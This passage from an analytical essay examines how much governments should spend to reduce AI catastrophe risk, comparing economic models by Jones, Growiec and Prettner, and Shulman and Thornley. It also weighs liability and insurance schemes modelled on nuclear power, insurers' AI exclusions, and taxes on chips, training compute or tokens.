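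| Risk of extinction over ten years | Best share in Jones's model | Best share if all ten years count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

With the other assumptions unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the risk exceeds about 2.4%. By a rough calculation, only about 15% of the simulated cases would still justify any spending. This undermines the claim that spending at least 1% of output is justified in most cases.

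Spending nothing may still be wrong. Jones assumes that even the first dollars do little, because a whole year of national output removes only a quarter of a percentage point of risk. The first $1 billion spent on a neglected problem might reduce risk far more than that rate implies. The optimal budget also depends on the probability of catastrophe. In the corrected model, it is zero at 1% and very large at 5%.

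### A tenth of consumption, every year

Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner reach even larger sums in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026). They ask what share of consumption people would give up every year, forever, to be certain of a future in which AI serves people well and the economy grows very fast, instead of facing some chance of extinction. They calculate that people would give up 87.5% to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction, assuming the economy would grow by 30% a year and the discount rate is 3%.

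The study also models a much lower risk, with a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance that an AI that behaves well at first causes extinction 50 years later. At this risk, people would give up 25% of consumption with the same growth and discount rates, and at least 12% under every other combination tested.

For an immediate risk p, their method reduces to

share given up = 1 − exp(−p × (ln C + g/ρ))

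Here g is the growth rate, ρ is the discount rate, and C is today's consumption divided by the level at which living is worth no more than being dead. Their results imply that C is about 47,000. That is roughly what a person in a rich country consumes in dollars each year, so life apparently keeps some value until consumption falls to about $1 a year. The table applies the formula to a 1% immediate risk at a 3% discount rate:

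| Growth if AI goes well | Consumption at which life loses its value | Share given up each year |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | $1 a year | 19% |
| 30% | $1,000 a year | 13% |
| 1.75% | $1 a year | 11% |
| 1.75% | $1,000 a year | 4% |

The last row is close to Jones's starting point. Avoiding a 1% risk to a life worth 180 years of consumption is worth 1.8 years of consumption, or 4.5% of annual consumption if people pay over 40 years. The higher estimates therefore come mostly from assuming an extremely rich future and a very low threshold for a life worth living.

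Growiec and Prettner also assume that the payment removes the entire risk. Their percentages show how much complete safety is worth, not how much to spend, because that amount can't buy complete safety. They nevertheless conclude that the world is spending far too little, which follows only if more money would reduce the risk substantially.

### Cheap measures and a break-even test

Shulman and Thornley use published risk estimates instead of a model of the whole economy. They combine estimates for AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war into a 1.85% chance that a catastrophe will kill at least 5 billion people in the next decade. They propose a package of measures against all three that would cost the United States less than $400 billion, and claim it would cut the risk by at least 0.1 percentage points.

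A catastrophe on that scale would kill at least five-ninths of the world's population, so the package would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans alive today, so the argument does not depend on valuing future generations.

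The argument's weak point is its assumption that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley support this by imagining many worlds consistent with current evidence and finding it plausible that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them, but that restates the assumption in another form. They also assume that spending is far more effective than Jones does. In his baseline, the same $400 billion would reduce the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points.

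Under cautious assumptions, the $400 billion package breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.062 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,600. Most of the money would go to biological defences, and about $10 billion to AI safety and governance. That $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe over the decade by 1 in 65,000.

A very low break-even figure is the best reply to the charge of invented precision, because an official need only judge whether the true effect exceeds it. The argument is weaker if the spending might do harm. Safety research could help companies build more capable systems sooner, or reassure them enough to take bigger risks. An official who is unsure whether a programme raises or lowers the risk cannot justify it by pointing to a low break-even figure. This is a reason to choose projects carefully, though it applies more to some kinds of research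 than to others. Testing whether a safeguard works, for instance, seems unlikely to raise the risk of catastrophe.

### The benefits of AI that caution gives up

Research costs only money, but slowing AI down also delays its benefits. Suppose advanced AI would cut everyone's yearly risk of death by 0.1 percentage points through better medicine. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would then lead to as many deaths, on average, as a 0.1% chance of extinction. On those terms, the delay is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk of extinction by more than 0.1 percentage points.

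Jones leaves this trade-off out of his spending model by assuming that companies will develop AI anyway. Growiec and Prettner do compare building it with never building it. The answer depends heavily on risk aversion, the η in Weitzman's argument:

| Risk aversion | Highest immediate risk of extinction worth accepting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 1 in 87,000 |

All three results assume 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. At a value of 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are, so a rich enough future can justify a large risk of extinction. At higher values, wellbeing has a ceiling and extra wealth soon adds little. Growiec and Prettner consider values above 1 more realistic, but their estimates of what people would pay for safety use a value of 1. At that value, people would accept a 45% chance of extinction rather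 than give up the technology.

### What governments have spent

Public spending on AI safety has been tiny compared with these sums. Shulman and Thornley mention $20 million in research grants from the US National Science Foundation in 2023. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the new US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Britain committed an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute.

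Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world, including private donors, spent about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020. By another estimate, about 400 people were working in 2022 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. These figures are old, and the totals have surely risen. There is also no agreed boundary between safety work and ordinary product development, so any total depends on what an analyst includes.

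One percent of American output is about $280 billion a year. The two American sums above total $30 million, and even ten times that would be less than a third of the $1 billion a year in Shulman and Thornley's package. The case for spending $1 billion is much stronger than the case for spending $280 billion, because a very small effect would justify the smaller sum, which would also leave almost all of the country's income for other uses.

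### Making developers carry the risk

A government can also try to make developers pay for the risk they create. Ordinary liability does this badly for catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing $200 billion of damage. Halving that chance would save society an average of $100 million a year but the company only $25 million. If halving it costs $60 million a year, the company has no financial reason to do so.

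Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes adapting the nuclear liability system. Developers of the most advanced models would be liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", which he defines as "events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses". Their liability would have three features:

- It would be strict, so victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless.
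- It would be exclusive, so victims would claim against the developer and not against other companies that used or supplied the system.
- It would have a cap, set well above what developers could pay themselves. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make them any more careful.

Developers would also have to carry insurance. Without that rule, Trout argues, the companies that most underestimate the danger would be the most likely to push ahead. Premiums would make developers pay every year for the risk of a distant and disputed loss. Because insurers have no actuarial data, they would have to study the causes of accidents, and they would inspect developers as nuclear insurers inspect plants. Insurers would probably have to pool their money to offer enough cover, so they would not have to worry about competitors profiting from their safety research.

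The nuclear precedent is a weaker guide to who could supply $200 billion. For a reactor accident, private insurers provide only $500 million, and the owners of 95 reactors supply most of the remaining cover. If six AI developers had to split a $200 billion loss equally, each would owe about $33 billion, and some could not pay. If insurers had to set aside the full sum at a cost of 5% a year, they would pay $10 billion annually, however unlikely the accident. Trout expects governments to cover the losses that private insurers cannot, which would return part of the risk to taxpayers.

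Lawmakers would also have to define the insured event. A reactor accident releases radiation at a known place, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns of disputes over what counts as an insurable AI incident and how much cover each kind needs. The July breach of Hugging Face is a hard case because nobody can yet say whether it "easily could have caused" a catastrophe.

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) defends comparing AI with nuclear power, though it concedes that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem less clear. Critics consider nuclear weapons a poor analogy for AI because governments control them centrally and the physical limits are plain. The paper answers this objection by distinguishing civilian reactors from weapons, but AI software is still much easier to copy and move than a reactor.

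### Writing the accident before pricing it

An insurer who has to model causes needs a list of possible accidents, and for AI much of that list does not exist. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes that one team write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes and a separate team of underwriters estimate how likely and costly each would be. Officials would then combine the estimates, and the teams would repeat the process as they learned more.

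The idea builds on an exercise in the federal terrorism insurance programme. In 2024 the government asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium in Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the time, the amount of explosive and the wind direction. Insurers estimated their losses from property damage, interrupted business and claims by injured workers.

Such detail helps insurers see which policies would pay out and how losses could accumulate. For AI, a scenario might specify which model fails, how many hospitals use it and how long they take to replace it. Keeping the teams apart makes sense because a vivid story can seem more probable than it is, especially to its writers. Carpenter and colleagues argue that the process could reduce excessive fear as well as complacency, since underwriters can assign an implausible story a very low probability.

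But insurers in the Atlanta exercise had to estimate only how much they would lose if the bomb went off. Estimating how often such an attack happens is harder, and underwriters have no more data on that than anyone else. If a team writes 50 scenarios and underwriters give each a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance because that is the smallest number they are comfortable with, the total comes to about 1 in 200 a year. The method is therefore much better for estimating the size of a loss than its frequency.

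### Insurers retreat before the catastrophe

By November 2025, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. WR Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any use of AI. AIG said it had no plans to apply its exclusions immediately, according to *The coverage gap* in the newsletter aicentral.

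Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American insurance industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states by the middle of the year but have made limited use of them so far. Many AI losses still fall under traditional policies, according to Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026).

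The insurers worry most that many customers will claim at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss but not thousands of claims caused by one AI provider's mistake. This is the common-cause problem from the reactor studies, because thousands of businesses depend on the same model.

A few insurers sell cover for AI failures. Munich Re offers up to $50 million for errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Trout's suggested cap is 4,000 times that amount. The head of Testudo, which insures AI risks, said that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. Some in the industry want the government to cover the largest losses, as it does for terrorism.

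The exclusions mostly concern ordinary businesses that use generative AI, and they are not a forecast of catastrophe. An insurer may refuse a risk simply because it cannot tell how large the total loss could be. Marsh, a large insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a step backwards and would cause more disputes. Insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks of 2001 because they had suffered an enormous loss, but some are preparing to withdraw AI cover before one has happened. If a rule required developers to buy large policies, there might therefore be no private insurer to sell them.

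### A price per chip or per word

Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that run most advanced AI, and spend the revenue on safety research. A tax on AI activity could work like a carbon price if each taxed unit caused about the same harm wherever anyone used it. A tonne of carbon dioxide comes close, because it warms the planet equally whether it comes from a car or a power station.

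Suppose a model adds 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe and processes 100 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one) a year. The expected loss is $100 million a year, so the charge would be $1 per million tokens. If the added risk is 1 in 1,000, the charge should be $10, and if it is 1 in a million, one cent.

The bigger problem is that the harm per unit varies so much:

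| Unit | How easy it is to count | Why the harm per unit varies |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Fairly easy, at the point of sale | The same chip can forecast the weather or run a cyberattack |
| Calculation used in training | Fairly easy for large developers | Better methods produce the same abilities with fewer calculations |
| Token | Easy for a company that runs the model itself, hard once others can download it | A few instructions to an agent can do more harm than a million lines of customer service |
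| Hour of work by an AI agent | Hard, since companies do not report it in a standard way | The danger depends on the agent's tools and access |

Training calculations are the strongest candidate for the basis of a charge, because lawmakers already use them. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and California's law applies above 10²⁶. But both laws use these thresholds only to identify which models need scrutiny. A charge proportional to training calculations would be justified only if a model trained with twice as many were twice as dangerous, which nobody has shown. Developers would also pay for the calculations they use to make a model safer.

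Each extra tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little warming, but the danger from an AI model doesn't necessarily grow with use. If a model has a flaw that could lead to disaster, most of the risk may arise when the company first gives it access to the outside world. A charge per token would then do little to discourage the release. An annual fee for each model, based on its capabilities and tested safeguards, would fit that risk better, although it would be more like an insurance premium than a carbon price.

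A tax meant only to raise money does not need to track the harm so closely. A 1% tax on $200 billion of yearly chip sales would raise $2 billion a year, twice the yearly AI spending in Shulman and Thornley's package. Buyers would pay it whether their systems were safe or dangerous, so it would give developers no reason to choose safer ones.
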